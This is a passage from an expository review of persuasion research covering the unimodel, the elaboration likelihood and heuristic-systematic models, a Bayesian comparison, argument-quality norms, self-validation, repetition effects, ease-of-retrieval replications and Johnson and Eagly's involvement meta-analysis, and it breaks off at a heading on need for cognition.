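Kruglanski and Thompson (1999), in *Persuasion by a Single Route*, proposed the unimodel, a theory in which evidence is any information that a person thinks bears on a conclusion. Evidence persuades her through a rule she already believes. Suppose an environmental scientist says that freon, a gas used in refrigerators, destroys the ozone layer and should be banned. One listener believes that anything that thins the ozone layer should be banned, so the claim about freon leads her to support a ban. Another has no such belief but thinks that experts are usually right, so the speaker's job leads him to the same conclusion. In the older models, the first listener would be on the central route and the second on the peripheral one. In the unimodel, both have combined an if-then rule with a fact.

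Kruglanski and Thompson compare arguments and cues to tablets and caplets of the same painkiller. One caplet may contain more of the drug than one tablet, but the drug works the same way in both.

This seems to conflict with the experiments on relevance, in which higher stakes made arguments matter more and cues matter less. Kruglanski and Thompson reply that the cues in these experiments were easier to use than the arguments. In the 1981 exam experiment, students learned from a short statement at the start who had written the report, and then had to listen to eight arguments. Students with little at stake might have relied on whatever came first and was brief, whether it was a cue or an argument.

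Kruglanski and Thompson reviewed 13 well-known experiments on the older models. They judged the cue easier to process than the arguments in all 13, and the cue came first in at least nine. But the cues were not always shorter. In Chaiken's 1980 study, the information about the speaker was about as long as his arguments.

### Long résumés and short arguments

If this explanation is right, a cue that takes effort to use should behave like an argument. Kruglanski and Thompson tested this in three experiments at the University of Maryland, with roughly 100 to 125 students in each. The students read a one-page résumé of a Mr Whittaker, then his letter in favour of comprehensive exams. There were two versions of the résumé, and both began with his bachelor's degree in communications. One then listed work on university curricula, and the other work on physical education, mainly for schoolchildren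 with special needs. All the students read the same letter, which contained two strong arguments and four moderately weak ones.

In the first experiment, the exam would begin either at universities including Maryland or only at Midwestern universities. In the other two, the exam always concerned Maryland, but half of the students had to keep a nine-digit number in mind while they read. The third experiment also included a résumé of only about 50 words. The table shows average attitudes to the exam on a scale from −4 to +4.

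| Experiment, résumé and readers | Expert | Non-expert | Expert's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, long, own university | 0.22 | −0.95 | 1.17 |
| 1, long, other universities | −0.54 | −0.01 | −0.53 |
| 2, long, undistracted | 0.71 | −0.74 | 1.45 |
| 2, long, distracted | 0.13 | 0.87 | −0.74 |
| 3, long, undistracted | 0.81 | −1.05 | 1.86 |
| 3, long, distracted | −0.43 | 0.65 | −1.08 |
| 3, short, undistracted | 0.57 | −0.52 | 1.09 |
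| 3, short, distracted | 1.08 | −0.78 | 1.86 |

With the long résumé, expertise helped Mr Whittaker only among students who were both motivated and able to read carefully. This is the reverse of the usual result for a cue. With the short résumé, distraction did not reduce the effect of his expertise. In the third experiment, résumé length significantly changed the effect of distraction when tested directly (F(1,118) = 6.10).

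The unimodel predicts that less careful readers of the long résumé will overlook the source's expertise. The results are slightly at odds with this, because in all three experiments these readers leaned towards the non-expert, though in the first two the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

A fourth experiment gave 174 students arguments for the exam without any cue. They read two one-sentence arguments and then six longer ones, and each set was either strong or weak. When the exam was ten years away, the strength of the short arguments changed attitudes by 1.27 points and the strength of the long ones by only 0.08. When it was due the next year, the effects were 0.20 points for the short arguments and 1.61 for the long ones. The short arguments behaved like a cue, although the test for them was only just significant (F(1,162) = 3.99).

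Both older models offer another explanation for the first three experiments, which is that the source biased readers' thoughts about the arguments. In the answering-machine study, a trusted source had this effect on careful readers when the message mixed strong and weak arguments, as Mr Whittaker's letter did. Kruglanski and Thompson tested this explanation using the thoughts students listed afterwards. Students' thoughts about the exam in general, together with new arguments they had come up with themselves, accounted for the effect of the long résumé, but their thoughts about the letter's own arguments did not.

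Kruglanski and Thompson concluded that this was not central or systematic processing as researchers had measured it. But that measure may be too narrow. O'Keefe, in *Argumentation studies and dual-process models of persuasion*, describes elaboration as including arguments that people remember or devise for themselves. By that description, the résumé had made motivated students elaborate, and had biased the result.

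### How the older models answered

The unimodel article drew 15 commentaries, including critiques by Petty and colleagues and by Chaiken and colleagues. Both groups answered mainly that the two models distinguish between ways of using information, and that neither model equates cues with information about the source or arguments with the text of the message. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) responded to the commentaries in *The illusory second mode, or the cue is the message*.

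Petty and Cacioppo had already written in 1986 that an attractive person's looks could be an argument for a beauty product, and that people on the peripheral route sometimes reason in complicated ways. In Chaiken's model, systematic processing includes careful thought about the speaker, so a student who studies a page of credentials is processing systematically. Under these definitions, both models can account for the long résumé.

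This is a fair reading of the theories, but experimenters had mostly treated the source as the cue and the message as the arguments. Kruglanski and Thompson point out that even in the answering-machine study, the measure of systematic processing counted only thoughts about the product's features. The reply also makes the models harder to test, because researchers can't tell from the materials alone what will serve as a cue.

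The theories still differ in some of their predictions, including how long attitudes last. Petty and Cacioppo expect attitudes based on arguments to outlast those based on cues, while the unimodel predicts that only the amount of thought matters. In a 1985 experiment by Petty, Cacioppo and Heesacker, attitudes lasted for 10 to 14 days only among students for whom the issue was relevant. But the strong arguments always came from a prestigious source and the weak ones from a source with little prestige, so the lasting attitudes might have come from careful thought about either the arguments or the source. A better test would have one group think about credentials and another think equally hard about arguments, then ask both for their opinions again weeks later.

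The unimodel also predicts that a reader impressed by an argument might overrate the author's credentials, just as credentials can bias how she reads an argument. Students in the 1981 study did rate the author as better qualified when the arguments were strong, though this could be a reasonable inference rather than a bias.

The clearest disagreement is about persuasion that seems to involve no reasoning, such as coming to like a product by seeing it often. The elaboration likelihood model counts this as peripheral. Kruglanski and Thompson doubt that such associations require a separate system of reasoning, but they acknowledge that this kind of persuasion might limit how widely their theory applies.

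They also accept that the older models work well when a short cue comes before a long message. But the order and length may differ. In court, lawyers may argue at length about an expert witness's credentials before she makes two brief points, and a magazine may reveal an author's job only at the end of an essay. In such cases, the unimodel gives researchers a reason to check which information is easier to use before calling anything a cue.

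### A comparison with a Bayesian model

A Bayesian model of argument also treats the source and the argument as evidence, and gives rules for combining them, in which the value of each depends on the other. If a salesman would say that a pair of headphones had won every listening test whether or not it was true, his claim is no evidence for the headphones, however impressive it sounds. The same claim from an honest engineer could be strong evidence.

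In *Comparing predictions from the Elaboration Likelihood Model and a Bayesian model*, Madsen and Wong (2023) tested the two models on the same 260 people. Participants read four stories in which a woman had to choose between two products or bets, such as two pairs of headphones, and a man recommended one of them. The man was either both honest and expert or neither, and he gave either data or personal opinion. To vary elaboration, the researchers described the woman either as experienced, with a lot at stake, or as inexperienced, with little at stake. Participants then estimated how likely she was to follow his advice.

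The table shows how far the average estimate moved from an assumed starting point of 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Feature of the recommendation | Change in estimate |
|---|---|
| Reliable source | +0.26 |
| Unreliable source | −0.17 |
| Strong argument | +0.11 |
| Weak argument | −0.01 |

Both the source and the argument mattered whether the woman was experienced or not. Adding elaboration to the statistical model raised the share of variation explained only from 55% to 56%. Its one small effect was that when the woman was experienced and had a lot at stake, a strong argument helped a reliable source more than an unreliable one (0.19 against 0.08). The Bayesian model predicts this difference for everyone, but it did not appear when the woman was inexperienced.

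Madsen and Wong conclude that the results support the Bayesian model and count against the elaboration likelihood model. But participants were judging the response of a fictitious character, so the experiment varied details such as how much she knew about headphones, not how much the participants themselves thought. The results show what people expect to persuade others, and people may not know that a busy shopper gives less weight to the data. Madsen and Wong acknowledge that these stories may not be an ideal way to vary elaboration.

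They also tested a stricter theory than Petty and Cacioppo's, taking the elaboration likelihood model to predict that arguments matter only when elaboration is high and sources only when it is low. In their sixth postulate, Petty and Cacioppo claim only that the relative influence of arguments and sources changes with elaboration. The materials may also explain part of the source's large effect, since each story contained two pieces of information about the man's reliability and only one argument.

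### Strong by definition

The criticism of argument quality also applies to the unimodel's experiments, because they used the same kind of arguments. Daniel O'Keefe argues that the pretest makes a central prediction almost impossible to refute. If careful readers in an experiment found the strong and weak messages equally persuasive, researchers would conclude that the arguments did not really differ in strength, or that the readers had not been careful, rather than that the theory was wrong. In his 1990 book, which *A Normative and Empirical Approach* quotes, O'Keefe compares the prediction to a discovery that "Bachelors have been found to be unmarried".

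The charge applies to only part of the theory. A pretest can almost guarantee that strong arguments will persuade careful readers more than weak ones do, but not that the difference will shrink when readers are distracted or the exam is ten years away, or that an expert's name will then matter more. Those results are still evidence about when people respond to arguments, even though the pretest doesn't show what they are responding to.

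Petty and Cacioppo acknowledged this gap, writing that they had ignored what makes "some arguments cogent and others specious". O'Keefe thought Petty and Cacioppo's strong arguments also looked better by ordinary standards, with more relevant evidence and less self-interested sources. He thought the most plausible explanation for their success was that they were better arguments, but testing this required a standard of quality that didn't depend on persuasion.

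Argumentation theory offers such standards as critical questions for each type of argument. If an argument credits a new exam with a rise in grades, one question is whether something else could explain the rise. Renske van Enschot-van Dijk, Lettica Hustinx and Hans Hoeken had two judges, one of them a lecturer in argumentation, apply these questions to the nine strong and nine weak arguments in Petty and Cacioppo's materials. For the strong arguments, 90% of the answers were satisfactory and 3% unsatisfactory, compared with 71% and 25% for the weak ones.

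This supports O'Keefe's impression that the strong arguments were better as well as more persuasive. It doesn't establish that the better reasoning persuaded readers, since the two sets of arguments also differed in how attractive the promised results were.

### Likely outcomes and desirable ones

Someone arguing for a policy usually claims that it will have some result and that this result would be good. In *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model*, Areni and Lutz (1988) objected that Petty and Cacioppo's experiments had mixed these two claims. A reader might reject an argument for exams because she doubts that they raise salaries, or because she believes they raise anxiety and doesn't want that.

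Areni and Lutz asked people to rate how desirable and how likely the results in Petty and Cacioppo's arguments were. Participants found the results in the strong arguments more desirable than those in the weak ones, but no more likely. Areni and Lutz suggested that likelihood takes more effort to judge. Most students know at once whether they want a higher salary, but they have to examine the evidence to decide whether an exam would lead to one. Van Enschot-van Dijk and colleagues' judges did find differences in likelihood, so the weak arguments seem to have had flaws that trained readers could see.

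Their experiment with 60 Dutch students then kept the promised results equally attractive and weakened only the evidence. In one weak argument, grades had risen by 34% after a university introduced an oral exam, but the university had also replaced all its lectures with tutorials in the same period, which could easily explain the rise. The weaker evidence made no significant difference to attitudes, whether or not the students expected to take the exam. Only 2 of the 302 thoughts they listed mentioned any of the flaws.

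Hustinx, van Enschot and Hoeken (2006) varied both components in a study of 120 first-year students at Nijmegen. The students read an article about a new oral exam, due either the next year at their own university or ten years later in Groningen. The results described were either welcome, such as higher marks, or less welcome, such as more fear of failure. The evidence for them was either good, such as a large study, or poor, such as one student's statement.

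| What the article varied | Attitude, strong version | Attitude, weak version | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desirability of the results | 3.96 | 3.51 | p < .05 |
| Evidence that they would follow | 3.87 | 3.60 | p = .18 |

The attitude scale ran from 1 to 7. The students wrote 123 comments about the desirability of the results, but only 22 about the quality of the evidence for them. Relevance did not change the effect of either component, contrary to what the elaboration likelihood model predicts.

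The comparison was uneven, however, because readers saw a much smaller difference in the evidence than in the promised results. Students rated the welcome results about 2.1 points more desirable than the unwelcome ones on a five-point scale, but did not rate the results as more likely when the evidence was good. Hustinx and colleagues then asked another 120 students about each argument as soon as they had read it. These students did find the well-supported results more likely, by about 0.4 points. The readers in the main experiment may therefore have missed differences they could have noticed if someone had pointed them towards each argument. The two effects on attitude were 0.45 and 0.27 points, too close to support the conclusion that readers ignore evidence altogether.

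The failure to find an effect of relevance is also weak evidence against the elaboration likelihood model, because students who expected the exam rated their involvement at only 2.57 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.30 for the others.

Other materials have produced different results. Albarracin and Wyer's strong arguments made the consequences of exams seem more likely, even to distracted readers. People can evidently recognise some differences in support, but even careful readers may not recognise them all.

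### Convincing and correct

*The Importance and Use of Normative Criteria to Manipulate Argument Quality* (2020) examines the weak arguments that researchers have used in studies. In some, the promised results were less favourable than those in the strong arguments, and in others they were irrelevant to the participants. A reader can reject either kind without checking whether the evidence supports the claim. The paper therefore argues for using independent norms to construct arguments, rather than relying on a pretest alone.

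Researchers could then vary one flaw at a time to see which ones readers notice. O'Keefe expects even careful readers to notice some and miss others. For instance, research suggests that they give too much weight to a single example compared with a statistical summary of many cases. *The Perceived And Actual Persuasiveness Of Different Types Of Inductive Arguments* (1998) repeats his warning that an argument that meets the standards of argumentation theory may not convince a layperson. Pretests are still useful for finding out which arguments do.

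People can also reach correct conclusions without examining arguments. O'Keefe argues that it is often reasonable to rely on experts or on what most people think, because nobody has time to investigate everything. He cites Douglas Walton's example of someone who is late for a train, doesn't know where the platform is, and follows everyone else towards a tunnel. The crowd may be going somewhere else, but following it is more likely to get the person to the train than stopping to think.

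An argument can also meet the norms without being true. The Dutch judges who assessed the claim about rising grades at Duke University saw no reason to doubt the rise, and the text contained none. Someone would have to check Duke's records to find out whether Petty and Cacioppo had invented the figure, because even careful reading wouldn't reveal it.

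## Confidence in one's thoughts and ease of reading (from 2002)

In 2002 Petty, Pablo Briñol and Zakary Tormala proposed the self-validation hypothesis, under which a favourable or unfavourable thought changes a person's attitude only if she also trusts the thought. They call this trust thought confidence. For example, a student who reads that grades rose at Duke might think that an exam would help her too, but then wonder whether she knows enough about grading to say so. She may then give the thought little weight, even though it favours the exam.

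The hypothesis doesn't imply that confident people are easier to persuade. The table gives invented averages for the exam proposal, on the usual scale from 1 to 11. People who received no message average 6.3, and doubtful readers give their thoughts about a third as much weight as confident readers do.

| Readers (invented) | Strong arguments | Weak arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Confident in their thoughts | 8.5 | 4.1 |
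| Doubtful of their thoughts | 7.0 | 5.6 |

Confidence raises agreement with the strong message by 1.5 points and lowers agreement with the weak one by the same amount. The confident and doubtful readers might have read equally closely and written down the same thoughts. An experimenter who saw only their attitudes would find a smaller effect of argument quality among the doubtful readers and probably conclude that they had thought less.

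Petty, Briñol and Tormala tested the idea in four studies. In some they measured people's confidence in their thoughts about a message, and in others they changed that confidence. More confident people agreed more with the message when their thoughts were mostly favourable, and less when their thoughts were mostly unfavourable. The effects appeared mainly among people who were thinking hard, as one would expect, since someone with few thoughts has little to trust or doubt. *Self‐Validation of Cognitive Responses to Advertisements* (Briñol, Petty and Tormala, 2004) reported the same pattern in two studies of advertising.

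The studies that varied confidence are better evidence than those that only measured it, since people may be confident in a thought because it is sound. Varying confidence through something irrelevant to the argument avoids this problem. In one experiment, students who believed they were testing headphones nodded or shook their heads while listening to an editorial. According to Innovations Report's *Nodding or shaking your head may even influence your own thoughts*, nodding made students agree more with good arguments but less with poor ones. Petty's explanation was that nodding made them surer of whatever they were thinking, including their objections.

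### Before the message or after it

But the students nodded while they listened, so the same pattern would appear if nodding had simply made them pay more attention. A variable introduced after the message can't change how closely people attended to it, but it can change how much they trust their reactions.

In *Happiness Versus Sadness as a Determinant of Thought Confidence in Persuasion* (Briñol, Petty and Barden, 2007), people read a strong or weak message and listed their thoughts before the experimenters made them feel happy or sad. The happy people were more confident in their thoughts, and argument quality had more effect on their attitudes. In earlier experiments, a good mood before the message had often reduced the effect of argument quality, apparently by making people think less.

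Bless, Mackie and Schwarz had already found much the same effect when a good mood came after the message, but they thought it occurred because happy people relied on their overall impression of the arguments. In their follow-up, the effect disappeared among people who had only counted the arguments. This result fits either explanation, since these people had no impression of the arguments' quality to recall and few thoughts about it to trust.

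Independent tests of self-validation are hard to find. FORRT's *FLoRA Replication Atlas* covers 137 studies first published in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, where the nodding and happiness experiments appeared, but it has no entry for either. Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of the 2002 studies. Most of the support comes from conceptual replications by Briñol, Petty and their collaborators, which test the same idea with new materials. These show that the idea applies to more than one topic, but researchers can easily blame a failed conceptual replication on the new materials and leave it unpublished.

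A related finding has failed a direct test. Uma Karmarkar and Tormala had reported that experts persuade more when they sound unsure, and non-experts when they sound certain. FORRT's *Believe Me, I Have No Idea What I'm Talking About* records a 2024 replication by Løhre and colleagues in which sounding certain made experts slightly more persuasive (by 0.28 standard deviations) and had no reliable effect for non-experts (0.10). This result concerns the speaker's confidence, so it isn't direct evidence against a theory about the reader's confidence.

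### Why familiar statements seem true

People may also trust a claim because it was easy to take in. Psychologists call this ease "processing fluency". In 1999 Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz found that people were more likely to judge a statement true if its colour made it easy to read against the background.

Repetition also makes statements easier to process. Moons, Mackie and Garcia-Marques (2009), in *The Impact of Repetition-Induced Familiarity on Agreement With Weak and Strong Arguments*, trace this research to a 1977 experiment by Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino. Participants judged statements such as "Lithium is the lightest of all metals". A week later, they rated repeated statements as more valid than new ones, whether the statements were true or false. Later researchers found this "illusion of truth" even when people had seen only part of a statement before. For example, a claim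 about the length of the Statue of Liberty's arm seemed truer to people who had recently seen the words "Statue of Liberty".

Knowing that a source is unreliable doesn't fully prevent the illusion. In a 1992 study by Begg, Anas and Farinacci, people heard statements from a man who always lied and a woman who always told the truth. When they remembered who had said what, they believed the woman more. But repeated statements from the man still seemed truer than new ones.

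Familiarity can be a reasonable guide to truth outside the laboratory. If several people have checked a claim and passed it on, someone who hears it repeatedly has some reason to believe it. Seeing the same sentence twice in one experiment may produce the same feeling of familiarity without giving any reason to believe the sentence.

### Repeating strong and weak arguments

Moons and colleagues tested whether careful reading protects people from this effect. In their first experiment, 39 women at the University of California, Santa Barbara, saw four strong or four weak arguments for comprehensive exams, mixed in with other arguments on the topic, for six seconds each. The exams were being considered either at their own university or at a distant one. The women then rated their agreement with those four arguments and four new ones on a scale from 1 to 7. In the second experiment, 52 students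 saw both strong and weak arguments, for five seconds each, and used a six-point scale.

| Experiment and relevance | Arguments | New | Repeated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, low | Strong and weak together | 3.78 | 4.57 | +0.79 |
| 1, high | Strong | 4.32 | 5.17 | +0.85 |
| 1, high | Weak | 3.34 | 3.20 | −0.14 |
| 2, low | Strong and weak together | 3.37 | 3.84 | +0.47 |
| 2, high | Strong | 3.85 | 4.15 | +0.30 |
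| 2, high | Weak | 3.11 | 3.21 | +0.10 |

Repetition made strong and weak arguments more acceptable by similar amounts when the exam was at another university, but it reliably helped only the strong ones when the exam was at the students' own university. Moons and colleagues concluded that familiarity helps any argument, but that careful readers notice enough flaws in a weak one to cancel the benefit.

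It is doubtful that relevance made the women in the first experiment read more carefully. Those in the low-relevance condition rated strong arguments 1.67 points above weak ones, compared with 1.47 points in the high-relevance condition. The second experiment is better evidence of this effect, since the difference was 0.49 points with low relevance and 0.84 with high relevance. But its evidence that repetition helped strong arguments more than weak ones in the high-relevance condition was only marginal (p = .07).

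Moons and colleagues also used the second experiment to estimate the influence of content and familiarity separately. They counted a rating of 4 or more as agreement and assumed that:

share of strong arguments accepted = C + F(1 − C)

share of weak arguments accepted = F(1 − C)

Here C is how often a reader judges an argument by its content, and F is how often she accepts an argument when she doesn't judge it by its content. If she accepts 60% of strong arguments and 40% of weak ones, C is the difference, 0.2, and F is 0.4 divided by 1 − C, or 0.5. Relevance raised the average C from 0.16 to 0.32 without reliably changing F, and repetition raised F from 0.56 to 0.67 without reliably changing C.

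These estimates suggest less protection than the attitude ratings do. The second equation, with the averages put back in, predicts that high-relevance readers will accept about 38% of new weak arguments and 46% of repeated ones, compared with 47% and 56% for low-relevance readers. Repetition therefore adds about 8 percentage points in the first group and 9 in the second. If repetition helped only strong arguments among high-relevance readers, C should also have risen with repetition in that group, because C is the gap between strong and weak arguments. A further analysis did find that familiarity was less closely related to agreement with repeated weak arguments among students with a high C. Careful reading may therefore help, but the experiment gives little reason to think it makes people immune to repetition.

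### When a second hearing helps

Repeating a message also gives people another chance to think about it. In 1989 Cacioppo and Petty played students a case for comprehensive exams once or three times. Strong arguments were only marginally more persuasive than weak ones after one hearing, but clearly more persuasive after three. Garcia-Marques and Mackie found the opposite in 2001 with a message about acid rain. Their participants distinguished strong from weak arguments after one presentation, but not after two or more.

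In *The Effects of Personal Relevance and Repetition on Persuasive Processing*, Claypool, Mackie and colleagues (2004) suspected that relevance explained the difference, since students cared more about exams than acid rain. In their first experiment, students heard the exam message once or three times. It came either from a faculty committee and concerned a change under consideration at their university, or from high-school students who had prepared it for a psychology experiment. In the second experiment, some students first heard the message as background noise while they read something else. Everyone then read it, believing that the exams would begin either the next year or in ten years. The table shows the p value for the difference in persuasion between strong and weak arguments.

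| Experiment and relevance | One exposure | Repeated |
|---|---|---|
| 1, low | .003 | .45 |
| 1, high | .25 | < .001 |
| 2, low | < .001 | .06 |
| 2, high | .001 | < .001 |

In both experiments, repetition made argument quality matter less when relevance was low. When relevance was high, repetition made argument quality matter more, but only in the first experiment, where students heard a recording at a fixed pace and could easily have missed things the first time. In the second, the high-relevance students were already good at telling strong arguments from weak ones after one careful reading.

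In the first experiment, the low-relevance students distinguished strong from weak arguments after one hearing and the high-relevance students did not, the reverse of what the elaboration likelihood model predicts. The two groups didn't differ reliably (p = .18), but part of the apparent benefit of repetition could come from an unusually poor result after one hearing. The relevance conditions also differed in who had written the message.

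The two sets of experiments agree fairly well for motivated people. In Moons and colleagues' first experiment, repetition also widened the gap between strong and weak arguments among high-relevance readers, from 0.98 points for new arguments to 1.97 for repeated ones. Reading the arguments again seems to help people who want to judge them and need more time.

The results for unmotivated people are harder to reconcile. Repetition nearly removed the effect of argument quality in Claypool and colleagues' experiments, but left it intact in Moons and colleagues'. This may be because the teams asked different questions. Moons and colleagues' students rated individual arguments with the text in front of them, while Claypool and colleagues' students gave their opinion of the exams. Albarracin and Wyer's distracted readers could also tell good arguments from bad ones but didn't use the difference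 when forming their overall opinion.

### Whether the feeling of ease does the work

Fluency researchers often assume that the feeling of ease itself changes people's judgments. The largest test of that assumption concerns a related feeling, the ease of bringing things to mind. In 1991 Schwarz and colleagues asked people to list either six or twelve examples of their own assertive behaviour. Those who listed twelve had more evidence that they were assertive but rated themselves as less assertive, supposedly because they had struggled to think of so many examples. Other researchers applied the method to opinions, for instance asking people for few or many reasons to support public transport.

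Tormala and colleagues suggested in 2002 that the ease of thinking of reasons might affect people's opinions by making them more confident in those reasons. Someone who easily thinks of three reasons may trust them more than someone who struggles to think of ten. Alternatively, the person who struggles may also think of opposing reasons, in which case those reasons, rather than the feeling of difficulty, would affect their opinion.

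Weingarten and Hutchinson (2018), in *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?*, combined 582 results from 263 studies. In studies designed to produce the standard effect, where people judged the same thing they had listed examples of, the average correlation between the task and the judgment was 0.253. For studies that also measured felt ease, the researchers split the effect into a part that ran through the feeling (0.114) and a part that didn't (0.105), so felt ease accounted for about half of it. The estimate for felt ease relies on a correlation between reported ease and judgments, because experimenters controlled how many examples people listed, not how easy it felt.

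Experiments provide some support for the feeling's role, since the effect shrank or reversed when people had another explanation for their difficulty, such as distracting music. Something similar happened when Schwarz and Clore's telephone interviewers mentioned the weather. Involvement slightly strengthened the effect, which fits the idea that ease makes people trust their thoughts, but other attempts to make people think more deeply weakened the effect.

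The size of the overall effect is also disputed. Weingarten and Hutchinson estimated that publication bias, the tendency for journals to receive and print mainly successful results, had inflated it by up to a third. Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) reanalysed their data and found that seven results, each from fewer than ten people, strongly influenced the correction. Giving larger samples more weight reduced the corrected average to 0.006. A new analysis of 128 published tests also gave an average near zero. Although 83% of those tests were statistically significant, the distribution of their p values suggested that only about 8% of all the tests researchers had run would have been.

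Corrections for publication bias rest on assumptions about why small studies find larger effects, and two reasonable methods can disagree, as they do here. Replications mostly avoid this problem. According to Replication Index, a repeat of the assertiveness study with 1,323 people from a nationally representative sample did not find the effect, and neither did a preregistered replication by Groncki and colleagues in 2021.

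Some of the stronger remaining results involve judgments about which people probably had no settled view. In three studies by Ofir and colleagues, people who recalled a few low-priced products thought a shop was cheaper than did people who recalled many. By contrast, most adults already have an opinion of how assertive they are, so struggling for a few minutes to think of examples may do little to change it.

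## Meta-analyses and replications (1989–2024)

Researchers have also tested the elaboration likelihood model's central prediction, that argument quality matters more to people who are more motivated to think. They have found this interaction many times, but their estimates of its size range from very large to near zero.

### Three kinds of involvement

Johnson and Eagly (1989), in *Effects of Involvement on Persuasion*, combined 38 studies that compared more and less involved people. They thought researchers had been using one word for three different things:

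- **Value-relevant involvement:** the issue touches a person's lasting values, as abortion does for many people.
- **Outcome-relevant involvement:** the issue affects something she hopes to achieve fairly soon, such as graduating without an extra exam.
- **Impression-relevant involvement:** she expects other people to learn her opinion and judge her by it.

The exam and razor experiments varied outcome-relevant involvement. Chaiken's first experiment, in which some students expected to discuss the topic later, is in the impression-relevant group.

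For each study, Johnson and Eagly divided the difference in persuasion between more and less involved people by the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's answers vary. An effect of 0.5 means that the message persuaded involved people more, by half a standard deviation, and a negative effect means that it persuaded them less. Some studies had not varied argument quality, so Johnson and Eagly had 182 students rate the available arguments from 1 to 15 and used the ratings to class the remaining messages as strong or weak.

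| Kind of involvement | Studies | All messages | Strong arguments | Weak arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value-relevant | 15 | −0.48 | −0.28 | −0.58 |
| Outcome-relevant | 20 | 0.02 | 0.31 | −0.26 |
| Impression-relevant | 5 | −0.17 | −0.17 | −0.17 |

(Two studies varied two kinds of involvement and count twice.)

The second row shows the pattern Petty and Cacioppo predicted. Outcome-relevant involvement made strong arguments more persuasive and weak ones less persuasive, and the two effects cancelled out in the overall average.

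Petty and Cacioppo cared more about the effect of argument quality at each level of involvement. Johnson and Eagly point out that they did not calculate this, because they were not trying to test the elaboration likelihood model. But it gives the same interaction as the comparison they did make. In the invented exam example, argument quality made 4.2 points more difference to careful readers than to hurried ones. Careful reading raised agreement with strong arguments by 2.1 points and lowered agreement with weak ones by 2.1, which also makes 4.2. The same calculation gives an interaction of about 0.31 + 0.26, or 0.57 standard deviations, for outcome-relevant involvement. This is approximate, because some studies contributed only strong or only weak messages.

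When an issue touched people's values, even strong arguments persuaded involved people less than others. Johnson and Eagly took this as evidence of a separate kind of involvement that makes people defend their opinions. The elaboration likelihood model could also explain the result. People who care deeply about abortion usually know a lot about it and already hold firm views, and under the model's fifth postulate, either the knowledge or the views could bias their thinking. Johnson and Eagly acknowledged this possibility but thought it premature to merge the kinds of involvement, and they argued over the distinction again with Petty and Cacioppo in 1990.

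The meta-analysis can't establish whether value-relevant and outcome-relevant involvement differ, because the two groups of studies differed in too many other ways. Nine of the 15 value-relevant studies used issues that people knew a lot about, while 15 of the 20 outcome-relevant studies used issues they knew little or nothing about. In most of the value-relevant studies, researchers also sorted people by their own answers instead of assigning them at random. In 1987 Michael Leippe and Roger Elkin varied outcome-relevant and impression-relevant involvement in the same experiment and found different effects, which is better evidence that those two kinds differ. No study in the meta-analysis varied both value-relevant and outcome-relevant involvement in this way.

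*The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion*, a doctoral thesis that Eagly supervised, reports two experiments in which outcome-relevant involvement increased the advantage of strong arguments over weak ones, but only among people who knew little about the topic. People rated their own knowledge in the first experiment, while the experimenter varied it in the second, so the second is better evidence that knowledge itself made the difference. The thesis concludes that this kind of involvement may have little effect on firmly established attitudes.

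This result may be consistent with Wood and colleagues' study of environmental messages, where argument quality mattered more to knowledgeable students. People who know a subject well may judge the arguments whether or not the issue affects them, so personal relevance would make little further difference.

### Ohio State and everyone else

The results of the outcome-relevant studies varied more than chance would explain. Looking for a reason, Johnson and Eagly noticed that the predicted pattern came mainly from Petty, Cacioppo and their colleagues. The one striking exception was Leippe and Elkin's experiment. Leippe, like Petty and Cacioppo, had earned his doctorate at Ohio State University in the late 1970s, so Johnson and Eagly put his study in the same group, which they called "Ohio State" for convenience. The last column below shows the effect for strong arguments minus the effect for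 weak ones.

| Researchers | Strong arguments | Weak arguments | Approximate interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio State | 0.56 | −0.58 | 1.14 |
| Others | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.13 |

The interaction was more than eight times as large in the Ohio State studies as in the other researchers' studies, where neither of the two averages differed reliably from zero. Moving Leippe and Elkin's study to the other group, or leaving it out, made little difference. Grouping studies after seeing the results tends to exaggerate the contrast between groups, but this contrast is too large to dismiss on those grounds alone.

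One possible reason is that the Ohio State researchers wrote better strong arguments and worse weak ones. The students' ratings don't support this, since the gap in rated strength between strong and weak arguments was about the same in both groups of studies. The topics don't explain the difference either, because most studies in both groups used issues that were new to the participants.

Two other explanations remain open. The Ohio State researchers may have been better at convincing students that an issue would affect them, even though other teams followed nearly the same procedure. If so, the Ohio State figures are a better guide to what happens when people believe that an issue affects them. Johnson and Eagly couldn't test this explanation because forty per cent of the outcome-relevant studies had no suitable check on whether students were convinced. They also suggest that the Ohio State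 researchers may have avoided publishing weak results, while researchers less committed to the theory published theirs. In that case, the other researchers' figures would be closer to the truth.

The evidence was also narrow, since 11 of the 20 studies used comprehensive exams as their topic and only one used a question of social policy. One of the larger exceptions was Akiva Liberman's study about replacing multiple-choice exams with essays. Students were not more persuaded by strong arguments when the issue affected them, although they acknowledged that the arguments were strong. Johnson and Eagly suggest that the students' years of taking exams outweighed anything in the message.

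The results for weak arguments varied most. A careful reader can find the arguments for a proposal weak without concluding that the proposal is bad, so she may keep her opinion and wait for better information. Under Chaiken's sufficiency principle, she would still be less confident than she wanted to be.

### An average and the next study

An average effect can be reliably positive even if many individual studies find no effect or the opposite effect. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, recommend reporting a prediction interval, the range in which the effect in a new, similar study would probably fall. A confidence interval estimates only where the average effect lies.

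Johnson and Eagly report an average effect of 0.31 (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.43) for outcome-relevant involvement when arguments were strong. A rough calculation from their figures, treating the studies as equally large, gives a prediction interval from about −0.3 to 0.9. Involvement made strong arguments more persuasive on average, but a new experiment could easily have found no effect or a modest one in the opposite direction.

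Such variation is normal in persuasion research. O'Keefe and Hoeken examined 1,149 studies of 30 choices that writers face, such as whether to tell a story or mention the other side's case. The typical average effect was a correlation of about 0.10, equivalent to a fifth of a standard deviation. The prediction intervals generally included both positive and negative effects, even when the researchers took several moderating conditions into account. Research into when these choices work has mostly not made their effects predictable.

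### Need for cognition at twenty universities

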